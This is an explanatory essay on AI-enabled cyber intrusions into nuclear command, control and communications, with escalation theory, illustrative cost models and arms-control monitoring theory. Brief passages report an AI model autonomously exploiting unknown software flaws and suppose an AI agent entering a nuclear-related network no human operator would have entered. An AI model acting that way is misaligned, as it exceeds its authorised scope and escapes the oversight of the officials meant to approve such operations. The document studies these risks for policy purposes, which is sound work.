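# International cooperation against destabilising AI-enabled cyber operations: nuclear command, finance, and the predictability of AI systems

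## Nuclear command, cyber operations and the interests rivals share

Rival states cooperate through agreements, habits and communication channels to try to keep artificial intelligence and computer intrusion from setting off a war or financial collapse that none of them wants. The United States and China do most of the negotiating, but the nuclear risks concern all nine nuclear-armed states and the financial risks concern nearly everyone.

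The subject draws on nuclear strategy, computer security and the study of how AI systems behave, which developed as separate fields. The same separation exists within governments. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021), which American and Chinese experts wrote together over four years, describes nuclear commanders and cyber operators as separate communities with little contact, neither of which fully understands the risks the other creates.

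### From the sensor to the launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it has about 250 separate parts, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising it from 2025 through 2034. The system was built up piece by piece over decades rather than designed as a whole, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace it to a line of Arctic radars in the 1950s.

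Suppose a country fires a missile at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-course. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides what follows into four steps:

1. Surveillance: sensors on the ground and in space detect the event, identify it and report it.
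2. Correlation: analysts combine the sensor reports with intelligence.
3. Warning: staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check what the automated displays show.
4. Assessment: the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, report on the same event, so a fault in one need not mislead everyone.

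The assessment then goes by emergency conference call to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the President can authorise nuclear use. An order travels from the President to a command centre in the Pentagon and from there to missile silos, bombers and submarines, with a second centre in Nebraska and two types of aircraft in reserve. One of those aircraft, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the other type, the E-4B, is in the air at all times, while the Department of Defense says one stands ready to take off within minutes.

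An intercontinental missile can arrive in under half an hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they mean to launch on warning, but may have days or weeks in other crises. In all these cases, the system has to meet what American planners call the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help meet one half of the requirement can make the other half harder to meet.

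Besides satellites and command posts, Levite and colleagues count auxiliary systems such as power supplies as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because the rest of NC3 depends on them and a cyber attack might reach them. Messages travel over ordinary phone lines, undersea cables and commercial satellites as well as hardened military links. Older equipment had little exposure to hackers because it was separate from the internet, but that separation is ending. The U.S. Department of Defense expects cyber risks to accelerate as it moves these systems to internet protocols and links nuclear with non-nuclear command.

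Strategists call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional missions share satellites, networks or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that the hardened AEHF communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Levite and colleagues judge that China may run its conventional and nuclear missiles through a shared command system. An enemy who hacks such a system to win a conventional battle could damage nuclear command without knowing it.

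*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes an NC3 system built to retaliate with land-based missiles, which prioritises strict control by the top leaders over the system's survival under attack. A command network lets those leaders bypass levels of the chain of command. In 2019, early warning came only from ground-based radars on Chinese territory, though Cunningham expected it to become more sophisticated.

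China and the United States also use the term NC3 differently. According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the Chinese usage refers primarily to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Washington might therefore read a promise to stay out of "NC3" as protecting an entire radar site, while Beijing might read it as protecting only the programs running there.

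### Stability and the ability to strike back

Su and colleagues define strategic stability as having two components: crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, supports both. A government that is sure it can retaliate can wait in a crisis, and its enemy has little to gain by striking early. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is as much a part of that capability as the missiles are, because a submarine that survives an attack will not retaliate unless it receives an order.

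Strategic stability has other definitions. Since 2019 American and Chinese specialists have met in a track-two dialogue, meaning talks between non-officials such as scholars and retired officers, often with their governments' knowledge. They found they needed parallel glossaries to be sure of each other's meaning. The American glossary, published by the Brookings Institution (2024), defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind. This standard is much harder to meet than the absence of nuclear first use.

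China and the United States also disagree on substance. The Brookings Institution's *Chinese Perspectives on Strategic Stability Engagement with the United States* presents the growth of China's arsenal as stabilising because it secures mutual retaliation, while some American experts are concerned by it. When Levite and colleagues wrote in 2021, Washington had long accepted mutual vulnerability as the basis of its relations with Moscow but had not done so with Beijing. China mainly feared a first strike that would weaken its ability to retaliate, while the United States mainly feared that China would use force against its neighbours, several of them US allies.

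Inadvertent escalation, which can lead to a war neither side chose, happens when one state acts deliberately and another sees the act as more threatening than intended. An intrusion into nuclear command is an obvious risk because the defender may mistake spying for the start of an attack.

### Spying, attacking and working out who did it

Cyber espionage means entering a network to copy information, while a cyber attack means entering it to disrupt, alter or destroy data or systems. Security specialists classify incidents by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Espionage breaches confidentiality, while an attack targets integrity or availability.

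The distinction between espionage and sabotage is clear enough in principle but hard to apply to a live intrusion. An intruder needs the same foothold for either purpose, and someone who has mapped a network to spy on it has also done the reconnaissance for sabotage. A veteran cyber operator told Levite and colleagues, "When you are in, you are in." A defender who finds the foothold therefore has to guess what the intruder plans to do with it.

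The defender also has to guess who carried out a cyber operation and on whose orders. Establishing this is called attribution. Levite and colleagues give two cases in which the first attribution was, or could easily have been, wrong. Russian actors reportedly hijacked the tools of Iranian hackers and used them against targets in at least 35 countries, so some victims may at first have blamed Iran. The attackers who struck the 2018 Winter Olympics planted forged metadata imitating North Korean malware, and investigators eventually traced that operation to Russian actors too. Investigators had time to find out who was responsible in both cases, but they may not have time in a nuclear crisis.

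### Foreseeing what an AI system will do, and explaining what it did

Explainability is how well people can find out why an AI system produced a given output. The Brookings Institution glossary adds that the reasons must reflect the process that generated the output, which rules out plausible explanations made up afterwards. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the system will do, including in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

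A system can be predictable without being explainable. After a neural network has read the handwritten digits on millions of cheques, the bank using it knows its error rate to a fraction of a per cent and can plan around that. This is good enough for cheques, even though nobody at the bank could say, from the network's millions of internal numbers, why it read a particular scrawl as a 7.

A past error rate is good enough for a system that processes cheques because tomorrow's cheques look like yesterday's. Nuclear crises are rare and do not repeat in that way, which leaves little data for training or testing a system, as Su and colleagues point out. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. An operator who received a similar alert from an AI system could not rely on its past error rate, and would want to know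 what the alert was based on. Even understanding each part of the system would not tell the operator what the whole will do, because of what Shanahan calls emergent behaviour, in which fairly simple components interact to produce results that nobody programmed.

### Three interests

The first shared interest is in AI systems whose behaviour their owners can foresee and explain. People on both sides have argued for something close to this. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar cited by Su and colleagues, worries that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave leaders doubting its decisions in an emergency. An article on the website China-US Focus similarly argues that opaque algorithms and unreliable data can lead people into misjudgement. Shanahan fears that leaders will act with false confidence on a picture that AI has shaped without their knowledge. A state wants predictable AI in its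 own systems whatever its rivals do. It also has reason to want it in its rivals' systems, because a false alarm in a rival's warning system could lead to a missile strike on its own cities. This second interest is weaker, because a rival's unreliable weapon is also a military advantage.

The second interest is in avoiding destabilising cyber effects on nuclear command. Levite and colleagues report that many strategists believe neither the United States nor China would gain from damaging the other's capacity to command its nuclear forces, except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances. Levite and colleagues also acknowledge that intrusion is tempting, because access to a rival's NC3 could give early warning of an attack or reassurance that none is coming, and in a war it could offer a way to stop a launch. Each government would like its own system left alone but also to keep the option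 of entering the other's. They therefore share an interest in avoiding certain consequences of intrusions, which is narrower than an interest in ending them.

The third shared interest is in preventing attacks that could bring down the financial system. Levite and colleagues name a common interest in the continued functioning of the global digital economy, which is broader than finance, but the same reasoning applies. Banks and payment systems in different countries owe each other money and often depend on the same suppliers, so an attack may also damage the attacker's own economy. This interest is stronger for China and the United States, which have a great deal at stake in the common system, than for a government that sanctions have largely shut out of it.

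### AI inside nuclear command, and AI as a weapon against it

People often confuse the question of whether to put AI inside nuclear command with that of what happens when someone uses AI to attack it from outside.

According to Su and colleagues, discussion of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) focuses on three uses: strategic warning, targeting and decision support. The dangers are false positives, where the system reports an attack that isn't happening, and false negatives, where it misses a real one. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making, though he thought its use in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems was almost certain. Those systems are hard to separate from NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had already told Congress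 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. Governments have mostly responded by committing to human control, which means that people, not AI systems, make certain decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. States differ on which decisions the commitment covers and how much control it requires.

An outside attacker might use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, to find a way into a network that supports nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The attacker might also corrupt sensor data or orders. Cortino and Murphy add that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of the system in ways that look like an attempt to disable it, and that the target might blame the wrong country.

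A government can keep AI out of its own launch decisions without other states' agreement, and might reasonably do so even if its rivals did not. But its own restraint cannot stop a rival or a criminal group from using AI to attack its networks. That threat would remain even if every nuclear state perfectly kept a pledge of human control over launch decisions.

Cyber intrusions and the use of AI in NC3 affect each other. An AI system inside NC3 gives an intruder new targets for tampering, including its training data. Levite and colleagues warn that a state that has lost confidence in its NC3 after an intrusion may bring AI into its analysis and decision-making to compensate, or delegate launch authority to local commanders.

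### Measures, and the evidence about them

Arms control limits weapons, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did for a class of ground-launched missiles and New START did for the number of strategic weapons. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arsenals. NC3 has received little attention in the arms control literature, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 in Asia Pacific*. Cyber tools are hard to limit by treaty because they are secret and many grow out of ordinary commercial software. Inspectors can count missile silos but have no comparable way to count intrusion methods.

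No single body of evidence can settle whether the three interests will support measures of either sort. Theory can explain why an intrusion might lead to escalation and why states with a common interest might still fail to agree, but it cannot show how often either happens. Wargames and surveys record what people choose in an invented crisis, where they risk nothing. Shanahan considers such exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise under real pressure. Tests of AI models measure behaviour directly and can be repeated, but they cover only conditions the testers thought of and models that companies soon replace.

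Observed incidents show what has actually happened, but the public learns only of those that someone detected and chose to disclose, and secrecy is heaviest around NC3. Financial supervisors can draw on confidential data from the firms they oversee, but their warnings should be read with the knowledge that caution is part of their job. Earlier agreements show which commitments rivals have made and kept, though these often covered objects far easier to inspect than software. Official texts record what governments will commit to in public, while joint expert proposals show how much informed people from both sides can agree on when the result is not binding.

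## Theory: why an intrusion into nuclear command could cause escalation

An intrusion into a nuclear command network can raise the risk of war if the victim fails to notice it, or notices it but misunderstands it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) focuses on undetected intrusions. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has focused on misunderstanding, in several articles about wars in which neither side sets out to use nuclear weapons. A government that gets better at detecting intrusions will miss fewer but have more to misinterpret.

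### An advantage that has to stay secret

Most weapons lose some of their value once the enemy learns about them and can prepare, but nuclear missiles lose very little. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a single missile can destroy a capital city even if the defenders know all about it, so Soviet leaders could parade theirs through Red Square in front of foreign attachés. According to the bargaining theory of war on which Gartzke and Lindsay rely, states fight partly because they disagree about how a war would turn out. If they agreed, they could usually settle for something close to the expected result and avoid the damage of fighting. Showing nuclear weapons openly leaves rivals less to disagree about, because both can see that a nuclear war would ruin them.

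Cyber operations depend on secrecy. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. A state that wants to deter a rival by threatening its command network must give enough detail to be believed, but the rival then learns what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and conclude that such capabilities are far better for winning a war than for deterring one.

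Suppose that one state has secretly gained the ability to block another's launch orders, and that the two then find themselves in a crisis:

1. The intruder knows that the victim may be unable to retaliate, so it sees less need to back down.
2. The victim believes that its deterrent works, so it sees no need to back down either.
3. The intruder cannot correct the victim's mistake, because the victim would repair the network and the advantage would vanish.
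4. Both sides raise the stakes, each expecting the other to give way.

An intrusion into nuclear command could cause escalation even if neither government is reckless. Allies increase the danger, because a country that relies on the victim's nuclear guarantee may take risks it would avoid if it knew the guarantee had failed.

Governments seem to have wanted such an advantage for a long time. During the Cold War an East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an American programme called Canopy Wing. Its purported methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay admit the details are sketchy, but think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyber tools to these methods.

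In their analysis, if the target does detect something, what happens next depends on whether anyone has really broken in and whether the target can repair the damage in time.

| What the target finds | Nobody has broken in | Someone has broken in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Heightened risk of war |
| An intrusion it cannot repair in time | The rival can bluff, or the target feels it must use its weapons or lose them | The rival can coerce, or the target feels it must use its weapons or lose them |
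| An intrusion it repairs | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

A target that discovers an intrusion but cannot repair the damage learns that its position is weaker than it thought. It may then accept a compromise, which is why Gartzke and Lindsay consider discovery less dangerous than many earlier writers did. But it may also decide to fire while it still can. A false alarm can have the same effects, and it gives the rival an advantage it did nothing to earn. If the target can repair its network, the two sides again share the same view of the military balance, but the target now has evidence of its rival's hostile intentions.

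The danger varies between pairs of states. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a strong cyber power facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong side can get in and the weak side probably won't notice. They also consider the pairing of the United States and China dangerous, because the stronger side will almost certainly break in as insurance in case deterrence fails, and the weaker side has a reasonable chance of finding out. They expect deterrence between the United States and Russia to be sturdier, though less so than in the Cold War. These are reasoned guesses, since governments keep the relevant facts secret. Gartzke and Lindsay also think that such intrusions only slightly increase an already tiny risk.

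### A conventional attack that looks like nuclear preparation

Acton's 2018 summary of his research, the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, starts with a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia. Each side has good military reasons to attack the satellites, radars and transmitters that support the other's conventional forces. Acton calls such an attack incidental when that equipment is entangled with nuclear forces, because the damage to nuclear command is a by-product. His argument does not depend on either computers or a secret advantage.

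The victim may misread the purpose of such an attack. For example, if American missile defences were shooting down Russian conventional missiles over Europe, Russia might attack the American early-warning system to help its missiles get through. The United States could conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike on American territory, because an attacker planning such a strike would want to disable the same system. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

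The United States might escalate even if it did not expect a nuclear strike. Its strategy is to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, which requires sensors that can find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. If China began to destroy those sensors in a conventional war, American leaders could fear that their chance of limiting the damage would be gone by the time the war turned nuclear. Acton calls this chance the "damage-limitation window".

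China and Russia have more reason than the United States to fear losing their ability to retaliate. An American attack on systems that serve both their nuclear and conventional forces could look like the start of a campaign to disarm them. They might disperse their mobile missiles to protect them, and the United States might take that for preparation to launch. Acton thinks a state in any of these positions would be more likely to make nuclear threats or widen the conventional war than to use nuclear weapons straight away.

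Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, blames the growing risk on better non-nuclear weapons, more sharing of equipment, fewer backups in the American system since the Cold War, and war plans that include attacks on the enemy's command systems. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* likewise says the American style of conventional war makes attacks on an enemy's NC3 more likely, even when Washington is trying to prevent escalation. Acton also saw signs that China might move towards launching its missiles under attack rather than waiting to retaliate. A government with that policy has to decide whether to launch while its warning system still works, so damage to its radars would put it under more pressure.

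### Why cyber intrusions are easier to misread

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, applies the same reasoning to computer networks and finds several ways an intrusion could cause escalation besides the victim mistaking spying for an attack. Even a victim who is sure that the intruder is only spying has reason to worry, because finding spyware in a command network shows that some defences have failed and that the intruder may have learned where the victim's mobile missiles are. When a satellite photographs a missile base, by contrast, the commanders do not find out whether their camouflage worked.

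Malware can also spread beyond its target. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these may link nuclear and conventional networks. Malware aimed at an air-defence network could therefore unintentionally reach a system that carries nuclear orders.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had hacked into military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, later said that they had assumed Baghdad was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. A government that found malware in its nuclear networks during a confrontation would be similarly tempted to blame its opponent.

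Finally, a false belief that an intrusion has occurred could also cause escalation. A good cyber attack leaves few traces, so a government that thinks highly of its rival's hackers can convince itself that they have already succeeded. If an ageing computer broke down during a crisis, the failure would seem to confirm this belief. Unlike a false radar report of incoming missiles, which is disproved when none arrive, the belief could persist indefinitely.

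Levite and colleagues arranged these possibilities into four scenarios:

1. One state spies inside the core of the other's NC3. The victim may take the foothold as a prelude to war.
2. One state spies on a shared system, such as an early-warning satellite, or on a supporting one, such as an electricity supply. The spies may not know that the system has a nuclear role.
3. One state attacks a shared or supporting system for conventional reasons, with no intention of affecting nuclear forces, and affects them anyway or appears to be trying to.
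4. A state that distrusts its rival and doubts its own defences overreacts to a malfunction, an accident or a human error.

The fourth scenario requires no hostile act and is the one that Levite and colleagues expect to become more likely as states add AI to NC3. They emphasise inadvertent effects, which they consider the most important risks that China and the United States could address in the near term, though not the greatest threat to stability between them.

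### When a defender should react: an illustrative example

Suppose a government finds an intruder in its nuclear command network and must choose between waiting and reacting, for instance by dispersing its missiles. If it waits and the intrusion is a real attack, it suffers a loss of 100. If it reacts and the intruder was only spying, it suffers a loss of 10 because it has alarmed its rival needlessly. Reacting to a real attack, or waiting when the intruder is only spying, brings no loss. These numbers are illustrative.

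Let p be the probability that the intrusion is an attack. The expected cost of waiting is 100p and the expected cost of reacting is 10(1 − p). Reacting is the better choice when

100p > 10(1 − p), which means p > 10/110, or about 9%.

| Situation | Probability of attack | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of reacting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peacetime | 1% | 1.0 | 9.9 | Wait |
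| Crisis | 20% | 20.0 | 8.0 | React |
| Crisis, after a credible innocent explanation | 7.7% | 7.7 | 9.2 | Wait |
| Crisis, after a denial that any attacker would send | 20% | 20.0 | 8.0 | React |

The intrusion can be identical in all four rows. The defender waits in peacetime but reacts in a crisis because it starts from a different estimate of its rival's intentions.

In the third row, the rival says that it was only spying and supports this with evidence that is three times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false. Before the explanation, the defender sees a 20% probability that the intrusion is an attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. The evidence reduces the odds to 1 to 12, a probability of 1 in 13, or 7.7%. This is below the threshold, so the defender waits. A simple denial would not change the odds, however quickly it arrived over a hotline, because an attacker would issue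 one just as readily as a spy.

If the defender already thinks an attack is as likely as not, a credible explanation with the same three-to-one evidence only lowers the probability to 25%, and the defender still reacts. Explanations therefore help most when they come before the defender is that suspicious.

The threshold also depends on how much the defender would lose by waiting through a real attack. If it is confident that its forces would survive, it might lose 20 rather than 100. The threshold then rises to 10/30, or 33%, and the defender can wait even in the crisis. This fits Acton's view that spying on nuclear networks is less likely to cause panic in Washington, which trusts its deterrent to survive, than in Beijing or Moscow. The threshold also rises if reacting means doing something much worse than dispersing missiles. If a mistaken reaction and waiting through a real attack would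 each mean a loss of 100, the defender should wait until an attack is more likely than not.

### What AI changes

AI shortens the time available to work out what has happened. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. On the attacker's side, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. In the illustrative crisis, a defender with only an hour to investigate may have to act on its initial 20% estimate of the probability of attack, even though a week's investigation might turn up evidence that lowers the estimate below 9%.

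AI also lets one organisation run many intrusions at once. Suppose a defender in peacetime finds ten intrusions and gives each a 1% chance of being an attack. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is an attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is just over the threshold. If a single spy agency is running all ten for the same purpose, the combined chance stays close to 1%. The defender may not know whether the intrusions are independent, and might well take ten simultaneous discoveries as a sign of coordination.

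More people will be able to attempt such intrusions. Krishnan (2026), who spent six months tracing Chinese state-sponsored campaigns against American infrastructure, argues in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* that AI is making state-level hacking more accessible to everyone else. This revives an old fear of catalytic war, in which a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other. Cold War strategists occasionally imagined China firing a missile at one superpower in the hope that it would blame the other. Acton considers that idea absurd, but thinks a third party's cyber intrusion could have the same result by accident. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) connects catalytic war with AI. A government that knows teenagers or criminals could be responsible has a reason to hesitate before blaming its rival, though it may not hesitate for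 long if the rival is mobilising.

Defenders will use AI too, so automated defences may respond to automated attacks. A defensive program might cut off part of a network or disable the server from which an intrusion came. The other side's software could classify this as a new attack and respond before an official on either side had looked at the evidence. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a related hypothetical example in which an AI system outside nuclear command adds to nuclear risk. The system has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them could see a strategic threat.

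An intrusion that nobody ordered would be the hardest to explain to a rival. Ordinary malware can already spread further than its makers intended, and an AI agent that chooses its own route to a goal could enter a nuclear-related network that a human operator would have known to avoid. Gartzke and Lindsay want the president and the defence secretary to understand and authorise any operation against NC3, but they could not refuse an operation that was never proposed to them. The government responsible could truthfully say that it had not intended the intrusion, but its denial would carry little weight because a guilty government would say the same thing.

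### How far the theory holds up

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that most nuclear-armed states have both the incentive and some ability to break into nuclear command, but he stresses the operational difficulties of gaining remote access. Acton thinks a cyber attack could at best act as a "pause button", not a "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an enemy's nuclear command. A state with enough time could find other ways to send its orders, some of them not electronic. This limit weakens the argument about secret advantages more than the argument about misunderstanding. An intruder who can only delay retaliation has less reason to feel safe in a crisis, but a frightened defender may not know that the intruder can only delay it.

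Russian and Chinese experts have contributed less to this argument than American ones. The introduction to a 2017 volume of Russian and Chinese views on entanglement, with contributions from Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues, noted that the debate had been almost exclusively American. This matters because the theory is largely about how Moscow and Beijing would interpret what they saw. Acton found Russian experts divided. Three of them, one a former general in the missile forces, thought that Russia's nuclear command was probably not vulnerable to cyber attack because it is isolated and well protected. Another called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats. Acton reports that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into their country's nuclear command system.

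These theories also cannot be tested against history, because no cyber intrusion is known to have led to nuclear use. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, reports that researchers largely agree that cyber tools create dangerous incentives for nuclear use, but do not yet know which routes to escalation are more likely.

### AI on the defender's side

A model that can find software flaws for an intruder can also find them for the network's owner. Acton thought in 2019 that the balance in cyberspace might shift towards defence, and that this would reduce the danger of incidental attacks. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could also improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command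 brings opportunities as well as risks.

Keeping intruders out improves stability, but detecting them once they are inside has mixed effects. In Gartzke and Lindsay's scheme, a state that detects an intrusion avoids the danger of fighting with a deterrent that doesn't work, but it may face coercion or a spiral of hostility. A detector that raises many false alarms can create those problems even when there is no intrusion.

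Lin's 2025 article is the most careful attempt to weigh the risks of using AI in the nuclear enterprise against the benefits. He finds most recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons negative, and considers the fears in it reasonable but incomplete. He argues that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so it could be useful anywhere the nuclear enterprise uses computers. He knows of no serious proposal to let a machine decide whether to launch. The uses worth debating fall between that extreme and a word processor's auto-complete. They include predicting which missile parts will fail, combining sensor data, and flagging concerns about people with access to weapons.

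Lin's main example is a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified this as a real attack, because the tape supplied just the data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to see the mistake. An intruder could deliberately exploit the same weakness by feeding false data into a warning system. Leaving the final decision to a person would not necessarily help, since a leader whose only information comes from an AI system has little basis for overruling it.

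Lin therefore judges each use separately. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, companies are already doing something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check it against a known truth. It also helps if the rest of the system can run without the AI and an independent safeguard can limit the damage from a failure. Predicting when a part will wear out does well by most of these criteria, while assessing an apparent attack does badly because mistakes could be catastrophic and people would have only minutes to review the output. He doubts that states could verify an agreement to restrict such uses, and has more confidence in each state exercising restraint over its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without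 the necessary safeguards.

Lin singles out judging intent as a poor task for AI, because people cannot readily check the answers. AI could help a defender trace an intrusion, identify the code and close the security gap. But the defender's choice between waiting and reacting depends on whether it thinks the intruder meant to spy or to attack.

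## Theory: why rivals with a common interest may still fail to agree

Two nuclear rivals would both be safer if they promised to stay out of each other's command networks and each could see that the other was keeping its word, because a defender who found something odd in its system would have less reason to assume the worst. But to check such a promise, each side has to look at things the other needs to hide.

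### Enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of global output. Rivals could in principle save the cost of an arms race by negotiating the settlement it would eventually produce. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their mathematical model, if inspections had no drawback, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

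An inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that it deters states from trying. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal will work, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

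States can avoid the problem when their own spies and satellites can catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on such monitoring a "closed deal", because neither side has to open its facilities. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which their spies could count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses.

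After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not tell from outside whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, so it needed intrusive inspections. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed Washington would use them to help overthrow it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. A state may therefore refuse inspection even when it has no violation to hide.

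In the main model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both can arm. Their historical cases all concern physical weapons and forces, so applying the theory to software and intrusions extends it beyond those cases, though they briefly suggest doing so.

### A worked example

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states. A state that cheats undetected gains another 6, and one that cheats and is detected loses 20. These numbers are illustrative. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is

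6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p.

Rivals will comply only if the probability of detecting a violation is at least 6/26, or about 23%, because at that point the expected gain from cheating falls to zero. Monitoring can miss most violations and still deter them, because the penalty is much larger than the gain from cheating undetected.

Now suppose that monitoring also exposes secrets, and that each state's loss from this exposure is 60 times the detection probability. At a detection probability of 23%, the loss is 13.8, which is more than the 10 that restraint is worth, so no deal is worth making. If the loss is only 30 times the detection probability, it comes to 6.9 and each state gains 3.1 overall. States break even at a multiple of about 43.

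| Situation | Detection needed | Cost of exposure | Net value of a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure costs 60 times the detection probability | 23% | 13.8 | −3.8 |
| Exposure costs 30 times | 23% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Exposure costs 30 times, but undetected cheating gains 12 | 37.5% | 11.3 | −1.3 |
| Exposure costs 60 times, but each state's own spies already provide 15 points of detection | 23% | 4.8 | 5.2 |

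In the third row, a larger gain from cheating makes closer monitoring necessary, and a deal that would otherwise be worth making no longer is. In the last row, inspections have to add only the missing 8 percentage points, so a deal becomes possible even though revealing secrets does great harm.

The example treats exposure as a simple loss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure is a problem because the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise not to use what it learns. If inspections reveal enough, no division of the gains between the two sides will solve that problem.

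### Where nuclear command and finance fit

According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring has to be more intrusive when the banned item is small, quick to make, scattered over many sites or similar to something civilian. Monitoring does more harm to the inspected state when other secrets are kept in the same place, particularly if the military runs the site and the state is generally closed. They compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on building it into bombs. States produce the material slowly in a few large plants, but they could build bombs quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit every base.

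The core of NC3 resembles the case in which the harm from exposure is 60 times the detection probability, because either kind of inspection would put the inspected state's ability to retaliate at risk. To confirm that a warning centre does not use AI for some forbidden task, inspectors would have to examine its software, where they might find flaws. They would not be obliged to report those flaws, and as Gartzke and Lindsay argued, a secret way into a rival's command network is valuable only while it stays secret. To confirm that a rival's cyber unit has not broken into NC3, inspectors would need the unit's records, which would also show how it breaks into other systems.

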